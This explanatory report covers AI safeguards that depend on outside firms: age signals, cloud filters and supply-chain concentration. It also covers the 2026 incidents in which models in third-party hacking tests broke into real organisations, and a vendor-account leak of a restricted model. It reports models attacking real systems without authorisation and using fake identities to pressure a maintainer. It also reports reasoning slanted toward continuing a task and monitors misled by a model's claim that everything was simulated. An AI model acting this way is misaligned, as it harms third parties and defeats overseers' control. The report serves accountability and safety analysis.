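# When AI safety depends on systems the developer does not control

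## What it means for AI safety to depend on someone else's system

AI developers, the companies that train AI models and decide how to release them, use safeguards to prevent, detect or limit harm from those models. Many safeguards depend on other organisations. For example, an app store supplies a user's age range, an identity-checking firm confirms who a customer is, a cloud company watches for misuse, and a DNA manufacturer screens its orders for dangerous sequences. A system is an external safety dependency if another organisation runs it and the developer's safeguards work only while that system works.

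A 15-year-old opens a chatbot app on a phone, and the app asks the phone for the user's age range. According to Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy*, an iPhone works out the range from the birthdate on the user's account and shares the range but not the date. According to Google's *Understand age signals responses*, Android's equivalent returns one of four default bands (0–12, 13–15, 16–17 or 18 and over) and a code for where the age came from. The teenager then types a question, and the app sends it to a model that may be running in a cloud company's data centre. The cloud company may add its own check. Microsoft, for instance, runs both the question and the model's answer through classifiers that look for harmful content.

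In the last step, the developer's app has to act on the age it has received. ChatGPT's version for under-18s cuts back on graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic roleplay and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Google's page makes the app's developer responsible for this step: "You are responsible for providing age-appropriate experiences using these signals." Developers can also fail at this step. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of age limits on chatbots, argues that online services often can identify the children among their users but claim they can't and do nothing.

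Suppose, though, that the developer does its part well but the birthdate on a teenager's account is false. The phone reports that the user is an adult, the cloud runs the model, and the app serves its adult version. The teenager gets none of the teen protections, even though every piece of software in the chain works as its maker intended.

### Failures that leave the service running

When a chatbot's safeguard depends on a system the developer does not control, that system can fail and leave the chatbot running without the safeguard. The answers look normal, so nobody has a reason to complain. Companies usually worry more about a supplier outage that stops the chatbot from answering, which customers notice within minutes. An outage costs money and can hurt people who rely on the service, but a chatbot that is offline cannot show unsuitable material to a 15-year-old.

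*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a joint study by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, calls this sort of trouble "silent failures". In one of its examples, from 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package that mimicked a genuine component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models. The package stole data from the people who installed it.

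The same supplier can pose both risks. If Microsoft's data centre loses power, the developer has an ordinary outage, but if only the content filter breaks, the model may go on answering unfiltered. Microsoft advises developers to check that the filter's result contains no error object, which implies that an answer can come back even when the filter has not worked.

When a check returns no answer, the system that requested it can fail closed, which means blocking use until the check works again, or fail open, which means letting use go ahead. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* describes a mild form of failing closed. When the company isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the under-18 version and gives adults ways to prove their age. Some adults therefore end up in the under-18 version and have to show a selfie or an identity document to Persona,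 an outside verification firm, to get out.

Failing open puts children at risk. Outside the regions where law compels sharing, an iPhone user aged 13 or over who is not in a family group can set age sharing to "Never". The app then receives only a response that the user has declined or that the feature is unavailable. If the app treated a refusal as "adult", the children it is supposed to protect could turn off its protections by choosing "Never".

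Failing open and failing closed are policies for a missing check, so neither helps when the check returns a wrong answer. If a minor's account lists a birth year of 1990, the phone reports an adult and neither policy applies. Catching the error takes a compensating control, meaning a second safeguard that limits the harm if the outside system fails. OpenAI has one for ChatGPT, which estimates a user's age from the topics they raise, the times of day they log on and how long the account has existed. OpenAI can then move the account to the teen version even if the user gave an adult's date of birth at sign-up, though it acknowledges that the estimate is imperfect.

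### Four questions about any dependency

To understand this kind of dependency, it helps to ask what the developer assumes about the outside system, who controls it, what the developer can see of it, and who bears the loss when it fails.

Developers rarely write down their assumptions. A developer that relies on an app store's age range, for example, assumes that the account describes the person holding the phone and that whoever entered the birthdate did so honestly. Google promises little about the birthdate, since its basic category covers ages that users have supplied and that Google "may or may not have confirmed".

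In the age example, several parties control the signal. Apple and Google design it. A parent in a family group decides whether to send it, though in some places a legislature has taken that decision away from the parent. The developer has little influence. On Android, the developer can set up to three minimum ages of its own, at least two years apart, and change each once a year.

The developer sees less than the outside party knows. Google's page gives the example of an adult who has proved their age with a digital ID. In a region where the law makes age checks and sharing mandatory, the app receives a code for the strongest kind of evidence. Elsewhere, if the same adult chooses to share their age, the app receives a code that also covers people who simply typed in a birthdate, so the developer never learns that Google has better evidence. Such limits can have a good reason. OpenAI receives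 a date of birth or an age estimate from Persona but never the identity document, which protects the user's privacy but leaves OpenAI unable to check the document if it comes to doubt the result. The developer therefore lacks enough assurance, meaning evidence that would justify its confidence in the safeguard.

Often a person suffers the harm and a company has to pay or answer for it. In the opening example, the teenager suffers the harm, but under Google's wording the developer has the duty to act, even where the mistake began with a birthdate in a Google account.

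### Many hands

It is hard to say who is at fault in the teenager's case because of the "many hands" problem: when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to computing in 1996, pointing out that groups and organisations build computer systems, often with components made by others. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that the problem has grown worse. Companies used to buy components and build them into products. Now they typically rent services, which the suppliers run on their own machines and keep changing. Even a home thermostat may rely on a national weather service, which in turn relies on thermometers that belong to other people.

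Accountability here means that an actor explains its conduct to a body, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. This works only if the right actor does the explaining, and in a long chain that actor is hard to find.

A large part of the trouble is that a firm may see nothing beyond one or two steps along its supply chain, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. The firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records a two-step case in which ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI would have had to go through Microsoft to judge how ByteDance was using the models.

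The horizon explains why responsibility is spread across firms even when every firm is careful. To judge a risk, a firm must know how a system was made and how people use it, and in many chains no single firm knows both. So each firm tests its own part under its own assumptions. A phone maker can confirm that its software turns birthdates into the correct age ranges. The cloud company can measure how much harmful text its filter catches, and the developer can test the teen version on accounts marked as teenagers' accounts. All of these tests can pass while 15-year-olds with false birthdates keep using the adult version, because none of the tests covers that case.

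Cobbe and colleagues add a less innocent reason: providers write service terms that disclaim legal responsibility for what happens through their services and let them change or withdraw those services at will. They can do this because each customer needs the provider far more than the provider needs any one customer. In Cobbe and colleagues' account, the AI company is usually stronger than its customers. An external safety dependency can reverse this, since even a large AI developer is one of a great many app makers on an app store. It is less obvious whether a developer or the cloud company that sells its models needs the other more.

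This does not make every participant equally responsible. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some firms supply only supporting services with no meaningful effect on the outcome, so it is useful to ask which firm does what for which other. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. In a workshop run by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the survey behind the workshop, so the figure represents about 14 people, all interested enough in the subject to attend.

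### How concentrated the dependencies are

The larger danger in relying on outside firms is a shared-cause failure, in which several safeguards, or several companies' safeguards, fail through one common part. If every developer relied on a different set of firms, one firm's failure would do limited damage. The likelihood of a shared-cause failure therefore depends partly on how few firms everyone relies on. Cen and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, published data on this in November 2026.

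They started with 36 major providers of AI models and ran Google searches on each one for every month from November 2022 to October 2026, using words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". The searches returned more than 13,000 documents, mostly news stories, press releases and company blogs. The researchers ran a language model over each document twice to identify pairs of organisations and label the tie between them, such as supply, investment or regulation. They then merged duplicate names, removed unclear or irrelevant ties and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times. That left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties, counting a tie once for each month in which the press reported it.

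The researchers checked the language model's work by comparing 50 randomly chosen ties with the original documents. Forty-five were right on every point. One listed an established relationship as proposed, and the researchers could not check the other four, in some cases because the page no longer existed.

The concentration analysis covered only established ties between companies and used, among other measures, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities apply to markets. If company *i* has a share *s*ᵢ of all the ties, the index is the sum of the squares *s*ᵢ². If *N* companies have equal shares, the index is 1/*N*, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same result. The further this number falls below the actual number of companies, the more the ties are concentrated in a few of them.

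| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 79.2% | 39.7 |
| Computing and chips | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

Computing is the most lopsided. It includes 740 companies, but its index is the same as if it had 18 equal companies. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties overall. They also connect parts of the industry that otherwise have little to do with each other. Google has ties to 574 organisations outside its own cluster, and Cen and colleagues conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of firms that link clusters in this way.

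The ranking is partly a product of the search, since all fifteen companies at the top are among the 36 whose names the researchers typed into Google. The index also ignores the size of ties, and Cen and colleagues think that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. They also report that concentration is rising. The share held by the top 10% supports this, but the equivalent number of equal companies has also gone up, which taken alone would suggest that concentration is falling.

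The dataset has labels for safety and security, but the concentration figures do not separate out the ties that involve a safeguard. They show where AI companies' business relationships are concentrated, and the safeguards may or may not be concentrated in the same places. A search of public documents would also miss many of the relevant contracts, such as an identity-checking contract that neither side announced. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk on an early version of the project, Cen (2025) said that confidentiality clauses already hid a lot from the researchers.

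### Kinds of tie

What a developer can demand of an outside party depends on their relationship, and the closest relationship is a contract. A developer with enough bargaining power can negotiate the right to see logs, to be told promptly about failures or to send in an auditor, while one that accepts standard terms gets whatever the supplier offers. Contracts govern the test environments that outside firms run for developers, the vendor accounts and identity checks that protect restricted models, and the monitoring of misuse when a cloud company sells a developer's model.

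A statute can link a developer to another company's system without the two sides negotiating it. Google gives Texas as an example of a region where age verification is mandatory. The trade news site PPC Land reports that Apple announced an updated developer interface in a November 2025 notice about the Texas law, SB 2420. Where the law requires it, Apple fixes the age-sharing setting at "Always". Developers there also receive a signal about how the user's age was established, such as by credit card or government ID, according to Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games*. The legislature has in effect given developers more information about users. App makers also accept the store's own terms, so age signals depend on both statute and contract.

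Payments create a looser dependence, through network rules. Card networks set conditions for the banks and merchants that join them. A developer whose AI agents spend money is subject to those conditions through its bank or payment processor and has little say in them.

Developers have an even weaker connection to compute monitoring, which means tracking who uses large numbers of AI chips, where, and for how much computation. A developer may well have a contract with a cloud company or chipmaker, but the customer whose activity matters for safety is someone else, whose contract the developer has never read. Developers usually have no relationship at all with DNA manufacturers. A developer worried that its model could help someone make a pathogen may be counting on these manufacturers to refuse an order for the DNA, but it has no agreement that would let it audit their screening, and it may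 never learn which of them received the order.

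## The 2026 incidents in an outside firm's test environment

AI developers hire outside firms to test how well their models can hack. In 2026, during tests run by one such firm, Irregular, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations because test machines that should have had no internet connection had one.

### Why the tests depend on isolation

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how much it could help an attacker, so that it can decide which safeguards the released version needs. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Developers run many of these exercises themselves. They also hire outsiders, who provide independent assessments and more varied test environments than one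 company could build, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States, builds test environments and runs tests in them. A typical job involves at least thousands of simulated attacks, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The firm usually has 48 to 72 hours to test at least two models, the one due for release and another for comparison.

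A released model normally comes with classifiers that stop it from writing malware or helping with break-ins. Developers switch these off for the test because otherwise it would partly measure the classifiers, and the developer would learn less about what an attacker could do after bypassing them. The models Anthropic supplied still had their safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful acts, but that training offers less protection when the assigned task is itself an attack.

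Safety then depends mostly on the isolation of the test environment. A model with no route to the internet can attack everything it finds without harming anyone outside, but if there is a route, an unfiltered model ordered to break into a computer can reach real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. For these tests, the environment belonged to another company, and there was no compensating control. The failure also gave no warning, because a test machine returns scores in the same way whether or not it is connected to the internet.

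### What Anthropic found in its records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests on 23 July. It found troubling transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a run, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

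The review covered 141,006 runs in which one of Anthropic's Claude models could have accessed the internet. The three incidents occurred across six of those runs. In all six, the prompt stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machine was online.

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. Irregular's fictional target shared its name with a real web domain. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and got into its systems, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it, and the model used one of them to get into a security company that it had not set out to attack. In the last run, an unreleased research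 model also failed to reach its fictional target, looked for alternatives online and broke into a company's application.

By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion. These organisations bore the loss but had no contract with anyone involved and no way to know the test was taking place.

The first review also missed a fourth break-in, carried out in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts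 from tests, training and other work. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet use, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and nothing else as serious.

A test machine was online in January, and neither company realised it for about half a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that this matters for regulators, because laws that require companies to report serious incidents apply only once a company knows of one, and few other developers could afford a search on this scale.

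Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular reports its own rate as fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Both figures measure how often a model used the open connection to do harm. How often the connection was open would be a better measure of the fault, but neither company has published that number. A rate of one in 10,000 is also not especially reassuring for a firm that runs many simulations. At exactly that rate, and if runs are independent, a job of 5,000 simulations has a 39% chance of producing at least one incident.

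### Four developers, one fault

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models were affected too. In a post on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described much the same sequence: the models had been told they had no internet access, a misconfiguration gave them access, and one model broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Meta disclosed the next day that its Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another organisation. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta's spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

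Google was the last developer to confirm an incident. On 18 September, it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the Google case and the earlier ones stemmed from the same security issues, and that Irregular had notified all the relevant developers in late July. If that included Google, the company knew about seven weeks before the public did.

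This is a shared-cause failure. The four developers compete and train their models separately, but all of them relied on one firm's test environments. According to Irregular, models from several customers targeted the same real domain, so more than one developer's model attacked the same organisation. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) calls the firm a single point of failure in how developers test their models. The industry-wide figures on concentration could not show whether safeguards cluster in a few firms, but this safeguard evidently did.

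Because the incidents had a common cause, Irregular could look for the same fault in its other customers' tests once Anthropic had traced its own incidents to the firm. Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. With four separate testing firms, each developer would have had to find its own fault.

METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no sign of AI agents hacking third parties. This suggests the problem didn't extend to every outside tester, but the evidence is weak, given what Anthropic's first scan missed.

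### Whose job it was to check the connection

In its July report, Anthropic blames both a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and a "misconfiguration" of the machines. These are different faults. A misconfiguration means everyone wanted the machines offline and somebody set them up wrongly. In a misunderstanding, the two companies have different ideas of how the machines should be set up, and the engineers may have done exactly what they intended.

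Most of the public statements point to a misconfiguration. OpenAI and Meta both use the word, and Irregular calls the internet access unintentional. But a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that this left it unclear how to run the tests, which typically had internet access. The first lesson Irregular lists is the need for a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and agreeing on it with customers. That process would do little about an incorrect setting, so the incidents probably involved both a misconfiguration and a lack of clear agreement.

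How to prevent a repeat depends on whether the cause was a misconfiguration or a misunderstanding. To find a misconfiguration, someone has to test whether the machine can reach the internet. Preventing a misunderstanding requires a written specification before that test, because without one, an engineer who finds an open connection may assume the customer wanted it.

In their public accounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not say who was responsible for confirming that the machines were offline. Anthropic writes that carefully checking every internet path and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope with outside testers and sets expectations for isolation and monitoring, which suggests that its earlier terms were loose. Meta had blamed its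 contractor, but the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta questioning whether its own containment and monitoring were adequate and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

The senator's office had a point. Irregular ran the machines and could have tested the connection before each job, so the first failure was Irregular's. But the developers had switched off the classifiers and knew how much then depended on isolation. Anthropic also told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, without checking whether this was true. Even with only two parties, this was a case of the problem of many hands, because each company had good reason to check and could assume that the other had done so.

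Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This follows the engineering custom of "blameless" reviews, which look for causes rather than assign fault. The custom encourages candour, but it does not settle who should be accountable to the organisations the models broke into. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, and that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had informed regulators.

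### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular published its post-mortem in August 2026 and attributed the name clash to "human oversight". Staff normally check that a fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one, but this time they missed a little-known website. The firm also argued that such incidents are hard to spot. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, so ordinary security tools flag nearly everything, and the problems usually appeared late in a run, often after hundreds of steps.

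Anthropic's affected runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the time pressure was real: a 48-hour job might leave little time to read the end of a long run before the results were due. The argument about noisy logs is weaker. It applies to deciding whether a particular attack is part of the exercise, which can take judgement, but any connection to an outside address is a fault in an environment that is supposed to be sealed, whatever the model is doing with it.

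Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that the post-mortem gives three inconsistent explanations for the name clash: staff made a mistake, the website was too obscure to find, or the domain came into use after Irregular had designed the test. Irregular's proposal to recheck names continually would directly address only the last. Woodward also complained that an outside reader could not check anything in the post, which has no dates or total number of incidents. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said Irregular's customers had essentially hired it to solve the monitoring problem.

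Irregular also wrote that the developers' disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic had reported three incidents in three different scenarios. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Irregular meant only the clash of names. If it did, its post-mortem contains very little about the harmful software package, which affected the most systems. The Record faulted Irregular for not saying whether it had notified the affected third parties, but Irregular did write in the post that it made sure they were told.

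Other specialists disagreed about how hard the incidents would have been to prevent. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls keeping models offline a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests models before release, suspects that the field needs new best practices. Mittelsteadt is right about this fault, since the models didn't have to break out of anything. Fredrikson's view applies better to models that can escape a well-built environment.

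Semafor also reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Irregular doesn't want the cutoff to be permanent, because real attackers use the internet, so tests without it are less realistic. It promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular had apparently not published it by early December 2026.

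### How much was the models' fault

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the models behave as intended. It reasoned that the models had acted on false information they had been given. On 9 September, it wrote that it should not have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now saw two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working at a task even when this could do harm.

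The evidence comes largely from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through its transcript and changed what it saw next. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the history of the run, the copies were much more likely to identify the outputs as coming from a real system.

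Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked far less often. The research model had originally stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real, which Anthropic cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism. But in most of the reruns, it kept attacking.

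Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated that the environment was simulated. They were right, so they may take such actions less often on the real internet.

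These findings shift some of the responsibility back to the developer, because Irregular had no part in training the models. But they don't clear Irregular, since Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The harm required both an open connection, for which Irregular was responsible, and a model that would use it, for which Anthropic was responsible.

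So far the account of the models' behaviour comes mostly from Anthropic, which has an interest in it. By 9 September the company had signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. This meets much of what METR had said in July that such investigations should include, which The Decoder summarised as complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and reproduce the behaviour.

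### When the internet access was deliberate

During the same week in July, something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. In this case, AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. The developers had also allowed AISI to switch off their classifiers.

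AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

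AISI traced the behaviour to several of its own choices. It had accepted the risk of internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider quickly enough. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the models which uses of the internet were allowed. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained it within about an hour. That was much faster than at Irregular, but the alert came from AISI's general security monitoring because nobody was watching the tests.

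Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or about one in five. This rate isn't directly comparable to Irregular's, since AISI's models had open internet access by design and some of them faced a task that looked impossible. Still, the gap suggests that Irregular's low rate depended heavily on the circumstances of its tests, and that a developer shouldn't take it as a measure of how well the models restrain themselves.

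AISI's case also shows a developer depending on an outside tester's judgement as well as its engineering, because even a perfect check of the connection would only have confirmed what AISI already knew. The developers again found out late. OpenAI says it heard from AISI on 3 August, six days after the alert.

### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

After the incidents, Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. When it resumed them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to accept a set of conditions, which it published on 31 August. The table compares the conditions with the two cases.

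| Condition | Irregular's open connection | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default, with the isolation confirmed before every evaluation | Would have caught it before the first run | Would have made AISI justify the access |
| The model first tries to break out of the environment, under close supervision | Might have caught it | Little bearing, since no model broke out |
| Testers confirm that each task has a solution | Would not have caught it, but might have prevented some attacks | Would have removed one cause |
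| The prompt says what is in and out of bounds | Would not have caught it, but might have restrained some models | Would have filled a gap in the instructions |
| Live monitoring ends any run that goes out of bounds | Would have caught it once a model went online | Would have stopped the actions sooner |

Only the first condition deals directly with the fault at Irregular. An engineer can check it simply by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine, and this test works however the model behaves. The engineer has to repeat the test before every evaluation because someone may change the settings between jobs.

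The break-out rehearsal might miss a route that somebody had simply left open. Anthropic wants the model to make its attempt without internet access, ideally inside a second sealed environment, so the route could look closed during the rehearsal. The review of the environment's configuration, which comes before the attempt, would have had a better chance of finding it.

Live monitoring is the best compensating control among the conditions because it still works when the isolation has failed, but its effectiveness depends largely on what the monitor looks at. Anthropic tested its new after-the-fact monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the old transcripts. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model insisted that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this too. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught these behaviours.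 The conditions call for monitoring network activity as well as the model's reasoning, and a rule that ends the run on any outside connection applies regardless of what the model writes.

Under the condition on prompts, testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the model is told it has no access when it does, it has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. An instruction not to access the internet still applies if someone has left the connection open.

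When a test needs internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. This would have applied to AISI, which has since decided to justify internet access case by case and add its own live monitoring.

In its conditions, Anthropic says that the isolation "should be verified before every evaluation begins" but doesn't say who should verify it or require the tester to send Anthropic the result. If Anthropic takes a tester's word that the machines are offline, it will be relying on the same assumption that failed at Irregular.

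## Vendor accounts and identity checks for restricted models

Firms that test a developer's models need accounts to use them, and each account gives the firm some control over who can use the model. In April 2026, a small group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of these firms. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because it was so good at hacking.

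### Uninvited users

Mythos Preview was an early model in the line that later included Mythos 5. Anthropic used it to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026). An attacker could use the same ability to break into systems. Anthropic therefore started Project Glasswing, which offered the model only to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release.

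On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web dates the announcement to 7 April, so the group had used the model for about two weeks by the time of the report. Its members belonged to a Discord channel for finding information about unreleased AI models.

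Bloomberg's anonymous source worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. According to passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, this person had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work, and the group relied on that access. The source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage, and that it could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

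The source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group had access to the model, but they show little about how the group used it over two weeks. The only public account of that use comes from a participant, who had strong reason to describe the group as harmless.

An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). The company had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. It did not name the vendor, and Bloomberg withheld the name for security reasons.

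The latest public account of the outcome seems to be Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California state agency bulletin dated 28 April. It relays Anthropic's report that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control. The bulletin puts the number of unauthorised users at three, based on press reports. It doesn't explain how Anthropic reached its conclusion, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a post-mortem like the ones it wrote about the Irregular incidents. Anthropic's assurance is also hard to reconcile with the source's claim about other unreleased models. Revoking one account might have ended access to all of them, but that would mean the problem extended beyond Mythos.

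### The firms behind the access

The group got in through the contractor's account, but it also had to work out where to find the model. According to Bloomberg's source, it did so with the help of information from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI models. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

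The Mercor breach began with a compromise of LiteLLM, a free library that lets an application use more than 100 language models through one interface. Developers download it nearly 95 million times a month, according to TechInformed. An application that uses many AI services has to hold a key for each, so the machines that run LiteLLM are a good place to steal keys. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of the library. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched a machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a web address unrelated to LiteLLM.

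LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software for flaws. Attackers had compromised Trivy earlier, and stolen credentials reportedly let them publish under LiteLLM's name.

The public package registry quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes, too late for Mercor. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the experts it had recruited, states that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. Mercor writes that it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but the intruder had six days. Withdrawing a malicious package does not disable the credentials it has already stolen, which work until their owner replaces them. The letter, written three months after the breach, also mixes up two of Mercor's suppliers by calling LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which better describes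 Trivy.

The evidence for this chain gets weaker as it approaches Anthropic:

| Link | What happened | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy | Attackers stole credentials that opened the way to LiteLLM | LiteLLM, as its probable explanation |
| LiteLLM | Attackers published two malicious versions | LiteLLM |
| Mercor | An intruder used the malware to get in and downloaded data | Mercor |
| Mercor's data | It helped the group find Mythos Preview | Bloomberg's anonymous source |
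| Anthropic's contractor | A worker's permissions gave the group a way in | Bloomberg's anonymous source; Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a vendor environment |
| Anthropic | Outsiders used the model | Bloomberg, from screenshots and a demonstration; Anthropic later reported revoking the access |

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have Mercor's data, but Nolan found it unclear how the gang had obtained it, and Mercor didn't answer questions about the claim. Nobody has publicly explained how details about Anthropic's systems then got from Mercor to a group of hobbyists on the forum.

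Anthropic had some warning. On 4 April, three days before the Mythos announcement, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. Anthropic could have assumed that whatever Mercor knew about its systems was now public and made the new model harder to find. But a model's location is hard to keep secret, because many employees and partners have to know it, and knowing it is of little use without an account that has access. The contractor's account therefore mattered more than the Mercor data, and it would have been a weakness even if nobody had attacked LiteLLM.

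### How an identity service works

Controlling who uses a model requires identity proofing, authentication and authorisation. Identity proofing checks that a person is who they claim to be, usually once, when they open an account or ask for something restricted.

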